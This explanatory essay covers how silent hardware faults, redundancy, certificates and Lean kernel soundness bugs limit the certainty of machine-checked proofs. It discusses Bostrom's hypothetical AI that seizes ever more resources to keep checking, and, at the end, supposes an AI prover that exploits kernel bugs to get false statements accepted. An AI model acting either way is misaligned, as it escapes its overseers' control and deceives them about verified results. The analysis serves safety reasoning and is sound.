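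In the classic field study of memory errors, *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber (2009) followed most of Google's servers from January 2006 to June 2008. They found 25,000 to 70,000 errors per billion device-hours for every megabit of memory, whereas earlier laboratory studies had suggested 200 to 5,000. Each year, about a third of the machines had at least one correctable error, and 1.3% had an error that the error-correcting code could detect but not correct. Google shut those machines down and replaced the faulty memory modules.

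The errors were very unevenly distributed. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* reports an average of nearly 4,000 errors per module per year, but only about 8% of modules had any. Among the modules with errors, the worst fifth produced over 94% of the total. Random particle strikes would not cluster like this, so most of the errors probably came from permanently damaged cells. Heavily used machines also had two to three times as many errors as lightly used ones at the same temperature, as one would expect if programs kept accessing the same damaged cells.

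This clustering makes the average a poor guide to the owner's risk. Dividing 25,000 FIT by the number of bits in a megabit gives any one bit a chance of about 2 × 10^-8 of going wrong in a month. But if 8% of modules go wrong in a year, and each has one bad bit, the monthly chance for a given bit in a one-gigabyte module is below 10^-12. The first figure is much higher because it includes errors from the same bad bits thousands of times. The second is closer to what the owner needs and is also close to Gunn and colleagues' estimate for the critical bit in their primality test.

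The error-correcting code in Google's study corrected or reported almost all of the errors. On a computer without error correction, many of the same errors would have gone unnoticed.

Files on disk can also change silently. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a six-month test at the CERN physics laboratory in 2007 that wrote about 97 petabytes of data to 3,000 machines and found 500 errors on 100 of them. At that rate, a one-gigabyte proof file would have about a five-in-a-million chance of containing an error. The owner need not worry much about this, because a damaged file will usually make her checker reject a good proof.

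### Why defective cores are worse than flipped bits

Error-correcting memory does not check arithmetic. If a processor core adds two numbers wrongly, the memory stores the wrong sum with valid check bits.

*Cores that don't count* (2021), by Rama Govindaraju and other Google engineers, drew attention to processor cores that kept running but occasionally miscalculated, although they had passed the manufacturer's tests. Most software relies on the assumption that a broken processor stops working. Meta reported similar faults in the same year. It found silent errors on roughly one machine in 1,000, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*. Earlier researchers, who concentrated on cosmic rays, had assumed about one fault per million devices.

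Hardware errors go unnoticed partly because manufacturers spend little time on testing. According to Meta (2022), a chip's maker typically tests it for a few hours and the company that assembles the server tests it for a couple of days at most, but the server then runs for years. The errors leave no trace in the system logs, so Meta had to look for them by running computations with known answers, both on machines it had taken out of service and on machines doing their normal work.

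The most detailed descriptions of defective chips come from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI training. A quarter of the faults had appeared in tests before the chips entered service. Another quarter appeared within two months, a further 10% within six months, and the remaining 40% after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis pointed to ageing, in which heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. The chips' temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked normal.

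Different chips failed on different computations. One GPU made mistakes in a certain kind of matrix multiplication only when the numbers fell within particular ranges. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced another fault at ByteDance to a single instruction on one execution unit of a GPU. The unit's matrix circuits gave wrong results on inputs that its ordinary circuits handled correctly.

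If the owner's machine has a fault like this, running the check again on the same core may repeat the mistake. Lei and colleagues repeated a multiplication about 920,000 times on one of ByteDance's defective GPUs and saw only three different wrong answers, so two wrong runs could easily have agreed. The correct result was about −8.58 × 10^20, but the GPU sometimes returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

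A defective core is especially dangerous if it runs both the program that finds a proof and the program that checks it. Suppose the core wrongly treats two numbers as equal. The search program may use this false equality in a step of the proof, and the checker may then accept the step because it makes the same error. Random bit flips would cause this failure only if two of them happened in just the right places.

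Defective cores do not always fail, which makes them hard to find. Zheng and colleagues describe a training job that engineers ran ten times from the same starting point. In six runs, a faulty GPU made the loss, a measure of the model's errors, jump suddenly, each time at a different step. When the researchers replayed the computations that had exposed their defective GPUs, the proportion that gave a wrong result ranged from 100% to one in 100 million. Adding detailed monitoring made errors rarer on two of the GPUs, perhaps by changing the computation's timing.

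Standard tests miss many defective chips. Zheng and colleagues say that synthetic tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostic programs on eight faulty machines and caught only two, though all eight had already passed an earlier round of stress tests. Rebooting can also hide a problem. One GPU passed every test after a reboot but began making the same kind of error again a month later.

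### Counts from AI training clusters

Training a large AI model keeps thousands of GPUs busy for weeks, so even very rare errors show up. Zheng and colleagues note that Meta reported a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours when it trained models on 16,000 GPUs, and that about 1.4% of the failures were silent GPU errors. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days. That works out to about six silent errors in 21 million GPU-hours, or roughly 300 per billion GPU-hours (300 FIT). But Meta could count only errors that disrupted training badly enough for engineers to investigate.

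Lei and colleagues looked for the others with a monitoring system, Aegis, which compares results that should agree. For example, adding up each row of a matrix product AB must give the same totals as multiplying A by the row sums of B. Training also computes some intermediate values twice to save memory, and Aegis compares the two versions. When a result looks suspicious, Aegis confirms the error by comparing the result bit by bit with that of a second run of the same computation.

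In 35 million GPU-hours, Aegis found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or about 510 per billion GPU-hours (510 FIT). Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure in training. With so few incidents, the true rate could be anywhere from about 300 to 800 FIT by chance alone, and the clustering of several incidents on one GPU widens that range. The count is probably also too low, because the system checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications to save time and did not check some of the simpler operations at all. Other tests found one faulty GPU that it had missed.

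At 510 FIT, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Google reports one every one to two weeks in clusters of TPUs, its own AI chips, but the rate per chip cannot be calculated without the size of the clusters. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent errors among the new failures Meta had to deal with when it began training models on AMD's newer MI350X GPUs, but gives no rate.

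All 18 of ByteDance's incidents came from GPUs on which the error could be reproduced. Lei and colleagues saw no confirmed case of a healthy GPU making a single random mistake. When an event has not happened in a given number of hours, a common statistical rule puts the 95% upper limit on its rate at three divided by that number. Here the limit is about 86 FIT, or a probability of 1.4 × 10^-9 for a one-minute check, provided Aegis would have caught such mistakes. The owner's figure of one in a billion is therefore quite realistic for a healthy chip, but it could be far too low for a defective one.

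Memory contributed little to either of ByteDance's samples. Zheng and colleagues say it did not cause the errors in their sample. Lei and colleagues found one case in which a single bit of GPU memory changed and the error-correcting code did not detect it, although such codes are designed to correct single-bit errors.

### From a fault to a false acceptance

Most faults never lead to a false acceptance. Error correction removes some, others affect data that the program no longer needs, and some silent errors later cause a crash. In one of ByteDance's cases, a GPU miscalculated a remainder that the program used as a table index. The index was outside the table, so the program stopped. The engineers suspected a software bug because the line where it stopped was correct.

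Researchers study the consequences of faults by *fault injection*, deliberately causing faults and observing what happens. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated a data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates. They permanently fixed one signal at a time to 0 or 1 and ran 63 small test programs, which took more than three million hours of simulator time. Only 1.01% of the silent errors produced infinity or "not a number", so the common check for these special values would miss about 99% of the errors. Single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the bit-flip events, so experiments that flip one random bit at a time misrepresent what a defective chip does.

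The effect of a silent error also depends on the program. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected faults into training on a single GPU and found that the damage varied with the position of the wrong bit, the operation and the stage of training. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) introduced the use of real defective machines instead of injected faults. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* also used such machines and found that errors do more harm when training is already unstable.

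Training can tolerate a lot of error. When Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in a model's computations by 1% or 10%, the loss at first changed by less than 5%. A proof checker has no such tolerance, so a hardware error is more likely to make it reject a valid proof than accept an invalid one.

Suppose a checker spends equal time on each line of a million-line proof of a false statement, and only one line is invalid. A momentary fault that affects only the line being checked has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the invalid line, and even then it must turn a mismatch into a match. But a fault that damages the checking program itself could make it accept everything, as in Gunn and colleagues' primality test. A defective core could also fail on exactly the numbers in the invalid line. The fraction of silent errors that cause a false acceptance could therefore be less than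 one in a million or close to 1.

### A range for one check

Suppose the owner runs a one-minute check once, on an ordinary server that she knows nothing about. The GPU counts of 300 to 510 FIT give a probability of 5 × 10^-9 to 9 × 10^-9 that a silent error occurs during the check. Both counts missed some errors, so 10^-8 is a reasonable lower figure.

The proportion of defective machines suggests a higher figure. Meta found that about one machine in 1,000 was defective. On one faulty GPU, Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times and got a wrong result once. If the owner's check failed as often on a defective machine, the probability of a silent error would be 1/1,000 × 1/50, or 2 × 10^-5. This calculation combines results from two different kinds of hardware, and the training program probably did much more arithmetic than the owner's check would. But some of ByteDance's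 GPUs failed far more often than one time in 50, so 2 × 10^-5 is a cautious estimate rather than a strict upper limit.

If one silent error in 1,000 turns a rejection into an acceptance, the checker will accept a false statement with a probability between about 10^-11 and 2 × 10^-8. The worked model's figure of 10^-12 is about a tenth of the lower figure. For an hour-long check, the lower figure rises about sixtyfold, but the upper figure may rise much less if the same defective machines cause most of the errors.

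The one in 1,000 is the least well-supported number in the calculation, because none of these experiments injected faults into a proof checker. The upper figure would rise to 2 × 10^-5 if nearly every silent error produced a false acceptance, and the lower figure would fall to 10^-14 if only one in a million did.

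## How far can repeated checking lower the doubt, and when should it stop?

A one-minute check on an ordinary server accepts a false statement with a probability between 10^-11 and 2 × 10^-8. If that is too risky, the owner of the proof checker can repeat the check, preferably on other computers, and compare the verdicts. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952 lectures, published in 1956), John von Neumann worked out how much this kind of repetition can achieve.

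### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Von Neumann's machines consist of simple switching elements, each of which takes a few on-or-off signals and produces another. Every time an element operates, it gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of all the others. Without correction, the errors build up. One of his examples is a memory element that has to keep repeating a signal. If it starts correctly, the probability that it is still right after *s* steps is

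1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2ε)^*s*

With ε at one in a thousand, the element is right only about 57% of the time after a thousand steps, and its output eventually becomes unrelated to the original signal.

His first remedy is to run three copies of a machine and pass their outputs to a *majority element*, which outputs whatever at least two of its three inputs agree on. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the result is wrong with probability

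ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

When η is small, the copies contribute only about 3η². If the machine votes like this at every stage, the error rate settles near ε + 3ε² instead of growing. This requires ε to be below 1/6, because a less reliable majority element adds more errors than it removes. (A complete design also needs elements that combine signals which ought to differ, and for those von Neumann had to assume that ε was below 0.73%.)

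The formula never gives a value below ε, even if the copies are perfect. Von Neumann points out that the machine cannot be more reliable than the single element that produces its final output. His scheme also needs too many elements to be practical. Every extra step in the calculation triples the number, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10^76 elements.

He avoided both problems by replacing each wire with a bundle of thousands. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its lines are on and "no" if at most 7% are, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each computing stage, a restoring stage shuffles the lines and takes the majority value of small groups of them. In the simplest version, with groups of three, a bundle with 90% of its lines on comes out with about 97% on.

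If elements fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in fewer than one in a billion. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. Making the bundles 25% larger would make the computer about 1,600 times more reliable.

The bundles avoid the limit set by the last element's error rate only because the answer is itself a bundle. The owner wants a single word, so some device has to count the lines and print "accepted" or "rejected". If that device prints the wrong word once in a billion times, a false statement will be printed as "accepted" at least about that often, whatever machinery comes before the printer. The printed verdict can therefore multiply the odds that the theorem is true by at most about a billion, or 90 decibels, although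 the owner's credence will also depend on how sure she was beforehand.

### What later theorems added

Von Neumann's argument suggested that roughly *L* log *L* unreliable parts could replace a circuit of *L* perfect ones. According to Pippenger's *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise* (1986), Dobrushin and Ortyukov proved this rigorously and also argued that some functions need the logarithmic factor. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis thought the second argument contained mistakes, and in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* they gave a new proof for one such function, parity, which tells whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. But Pippenger had already shown in *On Networks of Noisy Gates* (1985) that a constant factor is enough for almost all functions.

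There are also limits on how often the parts can fail. Pippenger proved that three-input elements that fail at least a third of the time cannot compute reliably in circuits where each output feeds only one other element. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) credits Hajek and Weller with finding the exact limit for such circuits, von Neumann's 1/6. Real chips fail far too rarely for these limits to matter in practice.

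Von Neumann had to assume that the complicated wiring between his elements never failed. Gács (1986) dropped this assumption in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*. His machine is a row of identical cells, each connected only to its neighbours, and it can carry out arbitrarily large computations even though every cell errs with some constant probability. The error-correcting organisation exists only in software, so errors damage it too, and it has to keep repairing itself. Simple rules fail at this. For example, if each cell copies the majority of itself and its two neighbours, a run of two or more wrong cells never shrinks.

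Gács assumes that encoding the input and decoding the output are free of errors. He argues that decoding only interprets the result for an outside observer, while inside an unreliable machine "information must live in encoded form". That is reasonable for a theory of machines, since one computation can pass its encoded output straight to the next. But the owner is an outside observer, so the last component's error rate still matters to her.

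These theorems mostly concern faults that occur at random and then pass. Gács remarks that permanent failures may matter more in practice but have not been studied in the same generality. Defective processor cores, which cause most silent errors in data centres, are permanent failures.

More recent work does not assume that errors are random. Anshu, Golowich and colleagues (2026) show in *Classical Adversarial Fault-Tolerance and PCPs* how to convert any circuit into one that works even if an adversary corrupts a large number of bits of its choice at every step. Simple repetition cannot withstand this, because the adversary can corrupt every copy of one bit. The converted circuits instead spread each bit over an encoding of all the data.

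Such protection requires extra bits. In *Tradeoffs on the volume of fault-tolerant circuits*, Krishna and Zémor (2025) prove that for codes that allow quick operations on encoded data, the number of extra bits per useful bit must grow without limit as the codes tolerate more and more errors.

### Two out of three

The owner has no need to rebuild her computer from bundles. She can run her check on three ordinary computers and believe whatever at least two of them report. Suppose each gives the wrong verdict with probability *q*, independently of the others. There are three ways for exactly two of them to be wrong, each with probability *q*²(1 − *q*), and all three are wrong with probability *q*³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

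3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³ = 3*q*² − 2*q*³

If each computer errs independently with probability *q* = 10^-6, a majority vote of three is wrong with probability about 3 × 10^-12, and a vote of five with probability about 10^-17. These figures leave out the device that counts the votes. If it garbles one result in a billion, the final verdict will be wrong about that often, and the fourth and fifth computers will add almost no reliability.

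Now suppose that 1% of each computer's errors come from a cause that affects all the computers at once, such as a defect in a particular model of processor. The probability that they are all wrong together is then 1% of 10^-6, and the majority is wrong with a probability of about

10^-8 + 3 × 10^-12

The second term now hardly matters. Adding computers would shrink only that term, so the owner's verdict would still be wrong about once in 100 million times, however many she used. Three computers are a hundred times better than one, whereas the simple formula gives a factor of more than 300,000. To come close to that figure, she would have to reduce the shared errors to about three in every million errors.

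In decibels, the first computer's acceptance is worth 60, and the acceptances of all the others together can add at most 20.

Engineers call this *common-cause failure*. The layered arguments for the collider's safety could also fail this way if several of them share a mistaken assumption.

A majority vote may not be the best rule for the owner, because a false acceptance may do lasting harm, whereas if a true theorem is rejected she can investigate and try again. She could instead require all three computers to accept. With independent errors, a false statement would then be accepted with probability 10^-18, and a true one would be rejected about three times in a million. Airbus used a similar rule on the A310, where two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by too much. But requiring agreement does not help when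 errors share a cause, because the computers then agree on the wrong answer, so the 10^-8 term is as large as before.

A yes-or-no verdict makes the problem worse, because any two computers that get it wrong give the same wrong answer. If they printed a long number instead, two unrelated errors would usually produce different numbers, and the owner would notice.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

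The 1% figure for shared errors was only an illustration, but for bugs there is a well-known measurement. In *N-version programming*, several people separately write a program from the same specification, and the finished programs vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested its supporters' expectation that programs written independently would fail independently.

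In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from the other program's.

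Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 tests with multiple failures. The difference is about a hundred standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

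Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than the average suggests. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from Irvine failed on all of those and 613 others. If their failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been less than one test. The shared bugs that Knight and Leveson analysed all turned up at both universities, so the explanation was not that students at the same university had picked up the same bad habits.

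Some of these bugs came from plausible mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but not when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task were hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar. People who work separately may still find the same things difficult and get them wrong.

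No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed together, so a vote among all of them would have given the right answer on every test. But the experiment shows that a calculation that assumes independence can be far too optimistic, especially for two or three programs. Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not extend to other applications. The programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Supporters of the method objected to the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that some of the objections misrepresented what Knight and Leveson had done and claimed.

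The same question has come up again because language models have made programs easier to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many machine-written versions of one specification. Versions from a single model might well share more bugs than the students' programs did.

Independence is also very hard to confirm when errors are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the levels of reliability that aircraft need. To show with 95% confidence that two of her checkers both accept a false statement less than once in 10^12 times, the owner would need about 3 × 10^12 tests without a joint error. At one test a minute, that would take more than five million years. Any claim that two checkers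 together are this reliable therefore rests on an argument about why they should fail independently.

### Why a certificate is better than a verdict

Consider two computers that have found out that the number 2^67 − 1 is composite. One prints "composite", and the other prints

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

The first output is only a verdict. A silent error may have produced it, and the only way to find out is to do the work again. The second is a *certificate*, a record that another machine can check. A patient person could even check this one by hand, by multiplying the two numbers, and the result wouldn't depend on how reliable the computer that found the factors was.

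When the Miller–Rabin test prints "composite", it can also print the random number that produced this output, as a certificate. A second computer can then repeat the short calculation with that random number. If the number being tested is really prime and a fault caused the first output, a second computer without a fault would get "indeterminate" and expose the mistake.

A formal proof works in the same way. If the axioms are true, a false statement has no valid proof, so no fault in the computer that searched for the proof can produce one. A faulty computer might write an invalid proof, which a working checker rejects, or a valid proof of a different statement, so the reader has to check that the last line states the theorem. If the checking is sound, the hardware that produced the proof adds nothing to her doubt about the theorem.

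A certificate avoids part of von Neumann's limit because it has no single last component. Many people can check it on different processors, with separately written programs, years apart. A bare verdict has passed through one last component, and anyone who relies on it inherits that component's errors. If ten laboratories accept the same certificate and the theorem is false, either ten separate errors occurred or several of the errors had a common cause. Nobody can rule out a common cause, but the laboratories can make one unlikely by choosing different equipment.

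Some certificates are also quick to check. In a *probabilistically checkable proof*, the writer encodes the proof so that a reader can verify it by checking a few randomly chosen bits. Anshu and colleagues note that this works even if a fixed fraction of the bits are wrong, since the reader's few samples will probably miss them. The reader still risks an unlucky sample, but further independent samples reduce that risk.

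Even with the certificate, the owner has to read the ten laboratories' results from a screen, and the chance that she misreads them limits how certain they can make her, however many laboratories there are. She can ask a colleague to read them too, but then she has to hear and remember the colleague's answer correctly.

### When another check is not worth its cost

Each check costs something, if only electricity and time, so there comes a point where the owner should stop. Suppose that acting on a false theorem would cost her a loss *L*, and that she will not act if the check rejects it. A check that lowers her doubt from *d* to *d′* saves her an expected *L* × (*d* − *d′*), and it is worth its cost *c* only if

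*L* × (*d* − *d′*) > *c*

Suppose an error would cost her a billion pounds and her present doubt is one in a million, so her expected loss is £1,000. Each check costs £1 and reduces her doubt a thousandfold. The first check reduces her expected loss by £999, so it is worth making. The second would lower her doubt from 10^-9 to 10^-12 and reduce her expected loss by only 99.9 pence, which is less than the check costs.

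A better checker would not change that decision, because even a perfect one could save her only *L* × *d*, which is now exactly £1. In general, once the expected loss has fallen to the price of a check, no further check is worth buying.

If the loss were a million times larger, at 10^15 pounds, the first check would save about a billion pounds, the second about a million and the third about a thousand, while the fourth would again save slightly less than it cost. The millionfold increase in the stakes therefore justifies only two more checks, assuming each check is independent of the ones before.

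If 1% of the errors have a common cause, the second check reduces her doubt only about ninetyfold instead of a thousandfold, and further checks of the same kind can lower the remaining doubt by only about a tenth in total. With such large stakes, she would do better to spend her money on a different kind of checker.

The rule covers only the next check, which is fine as long as each check saves less than the one before. Sometimes she will have to look further ahead. Buying a second computer for £500 may not be worthwhile if she uses it once, but it may be if she expects to check a thousand theorems on it. She should also include in *c* the cost of investigating false alarms, where a check rejects a true theorem.

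### An agent that never stops checking

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an agent that would never reach this stopping point. He imagines a very capable AI whose only goal is to make at least a million paperclips. After making them, it still cannot be certain that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted or its memories may be false. Making more slightly raises the probability of success, so it keeps making them.

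An AI asked to make exactly a million paperclips will stop making them at a million, but it can still count them again and again, inspect each one for defects, and build ever more computers to help it think of ways it might have failed. Bostrom concludes that such an AI might turn a large part of the reachable universe into equipment to gain a minute increase in the probability that it has reached its goal.

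Bostrom is right that the AI will never be certain, as the modest claim implies. But the owner wasn't certain either. She stopped at a doubt of one in a billion because the next check would have saved less than *c*. Bostrom's AI cares only about paperclips, so *c* is zero and any gain at all justifies another check. The trouble comes from combining unavoidable doubt with a goal that gives no value to anything else.

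The scenario also assumes that another check always does more good than harm. Recounting a million paperclips involves handling them, and the AI cannot be certain that this is harmless, just as it cannot be certain of its count. If each recount has a one-in-a-billion chance of losing or bending a paperclip unnoticed, recounting does more harm than good once it lowers the probability of failure by less than one in a billion. This weakens the claim that the AI always has something to gain by carrying on, but hardly refutes it, because an AI with many options would probably find some that help more than they harm, such as putting a stronger lock on the warehouse.

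An infinite series of checks can use a finite amount of energy. If each check took half as much as the one before, the whole series would use only twice the energy of the first. Bostrom's conclusion requires that the AI can keep reducing its doubt by taking more resources, and that nobody can stop it from doing so. Von Neumann's figures suggest that random errors alone would give it only a faint reason to expand, since a few thousand more lines in a bundle make such errors negligible. Errors with a shared cause would give it a stronger reason. More copies of the same computer would not help against them, so the AI would want new kinds of hardware, including for the part of itself that reads the other machines' reports.

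One proposed remedy is to have the AI stop searching once it finds a plan with at least a 95% probability of success. Bostrom objects that the first such plan it thinks of might be the one that makes success as probable as possible, which leads to the same endless expansion. A threshold alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the AI will stop, but the obvious fix is to require it to choose the plan that passes the threshold and uses the fewest resources. The threshold must also be achievable. If shared errors keep the AI's doubt above 10^-8 and its designers demand a doubt of 10^-12, it can't meet that demand with any number of ordinary checks.

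Limiting how much the AI can value success, or *bounded utility*, does not by itself stop the checking. The paperclip goal is already bounded, since it is worth 1 if there are exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. A check that raises the probability of success by 10^-30 adds only 10^-30 to the expected value, but the AI still prefers to make it because it thinks checking sacrifices nothing it values. Replacing "exactly a million" with "between 999,000 and 1,001,000" fails for the same reason, as Bostrom points out, because the AI still cannot be completely certain that it has hit the wider target.

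Including a penalty for checking in the goal is the remedy that addresses the cause. If success is worth 1 and the goal deducts 10^-8 for every check, the AI should stop once its doubt reaches 10^-8, since even a perfect check could not gain more than that. The bound on utility helps here by preventing the value of success from being so large that the deductions no longer matter.

It is hard to decide what the goal should deduct for. If it deducts for electricity but not for land, the AI has no reason to limit its use of land, and the original problem returns with land in place of paperclips. Its designers would have to include a deduction for everything they do not want it to take. The AI might also want to audit its own resource use, which it can never know with certainty, but the stopping rule limits these audits too, provided that the goal deducts for them.

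## How much certainty does a machine-checked proof give?

The owner's checking program had no bugs, and her theorem was stated exactly as she meant it, so only her hardware could cause an error. But real checking programs have bugs, and in the summer of 2026 people and AI systems found several serious ones in Lean, one of the most widely used.

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program that helps users write formal proofs and then checks them. Most of its code is for convenience, including the search procedures, called *tactics*, that fill in routine steps. This code does not have to be correct, because whatever it produces ends up as a complete proof in a very simple language, which a small program called the *kernel* checks. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large collaboration in Lean, describes the kernel as the smallest and most trusted part of the system. The kernel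 rejects any bad proof that a buggy tactic produces, but there may be nothing to catch a mistake in the kernel itself. A *soundness bug* is a kernel bug that makes false statements provable. People usually demonstrate one by proving the statement called False, from which every other statement follows.

The word "accepted" can therefore mislead the owner if the kernel has a soundness bug, the software underneath the kernel does not run it as written, the hardware fails, or the formal statement does not mean what she thinks it means.

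### Two proofs that referees could not check

Proof assistants became important to mathematicians partly because of two proofs that relied on long computer calculations. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest counterexample.

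The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-color theorem changed the meaning of "proof". He reasoned that a mathematician can go through all of a traditional proof, but readers of this one had to trust what was in effect a computer experiment, so mathematics had become partly empirical. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to be able to survey a proof to check it, but that this is not what makes it a proof. Tymoczko was right that trust in the computer run is empirical, but so is trust in a referee's brain. The best-known error in the 1976 proof, which Ulrich Schmidt found in 1981 and Appel and Haken repaired, was in the part that people had worked through by hand.

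Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof of the four-colour theorem in 1997 that needed only 633 arrangements. They admitted that they had not proved their compiler correct or their hardware infallible, but argued that a computer error was extremely unlikely to appear in the same way under every compiler and operating system they had used. This is a good answer to hardware faults, but a bug in their own programs would have appeared every time. Georges Gonthier removed that worry in 2005 with a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq, which includes a proof that the case-checking program is correct. A reader now has to trust Coq's kernel, which many unrelated proofs have also tested, instead of a program written for this one theorem.

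The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. After years of work, a panel of twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not certify all the computer calculations. According to Computational Complexity (2026), Hales wanted to convince the world that his proof was correct. He then led a project that completed a formal proof in 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle.

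The longest part of that proof was a check of hundreds of inequalities, which took about 5,000 processor-hours. Companies have measured 300 to 510 silent errors per billion hours in AI training clusters. At those rates, the chance of at least one error during the check was about 0.2%. Most such errors would have made the kernel reject something. Hales's team also repeated the whole calculation on a second cluster and got identical results, which makes an undetected hardware fault very unlikely. As with the four-colour programs, repeating the calculation did not protect against a bug in the software, in this case HOL Light.

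### Soundness bugs

All the major proof assistants have had soundness bugs. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Coq users had found an average of one critical bug a year. For a long time these bugs did little harm. *Talk on Formal Verification*, a 2016 discussion on a foundations of mathematics mailing list, quotes someone who knew of no case where a theorem with a published machine proof had turned out to be false. A reply points out that every soundness bug provides a trivial exception, because people demonstrate the bug by proving a contradiction.

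AI makes such bugs much easier to find. On 22 July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for one that Patrick Hulin had discovered with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where there were already simpler ways to cheat.

The next one was more serious. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof", and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes an explanation from Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect. Lean's users can define new types, including types nested inside other types. In some nested definitions, the kernel discarded an unused parameter before checking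 it, so a proof could hide nonsense there. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of False, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

In September Lean's developers fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of False, all found by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI using the company's internal models. One involved the kernel's record of earlier comparisons. If the kernel had found A equal to B and B equal to C, it treated A and C as equal too, although its conservative equality test might not have accepted that pair. The result of a comparison therefore depended on which comparisons came before it, and a carefully constructed proof could exploit this. Another bug let someone extract data stored in a proof. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as identical, so if one contains 0 and the other contains 1, then 0 equals 1. The third was a 32-bit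 counter in Lean's memory-management software that could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to corrupt the kernel's data.

Lean has several independent kernels, of which the main one is nanoda, by Chris Bailey. Its record on these bugs is mixed:

| Cause of the bug in Lean | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter in a nested type | Only an outdated version, because of a different bug |
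| Remembered comparisons | No |
| Data hidden in a proof | Yes |
| Counter overflow | No |

None of these bugs is known to have invalidated a theorem that mathematicians had accepted. Lean's developers say that the three September bugs need deliberately constructed input and do not matter to people who check only their own work. A rough calculation supports this. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains more than 200,000 theorems, and its maintainers rebuild it for new versions of Lean, so a theorem that depended on a bug should stop working once the bug is fixed. If none has stopped working, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a theorem depended on a fixed bug is about three divided by the number of theorems, or at most 1.5 × 10^-5. This limit is rough because the theorems are not independent and some bugs are still undiscovered.

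The worked model assumed that a faulty run accepts a false statement by accident, which made an acceptance worth 120 decibels. An acceptance is worth much less when the prover is looking for bugs. Suppose an AI system will try anything to get its proof accepted, and there is a 1% chance that it can find an exploitable bug. It may then get a false statement accepted with probability 1%, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that the statement is true by only about 100, or 20 decibels. This holds however rarely an ordinary proof would run into the bug.

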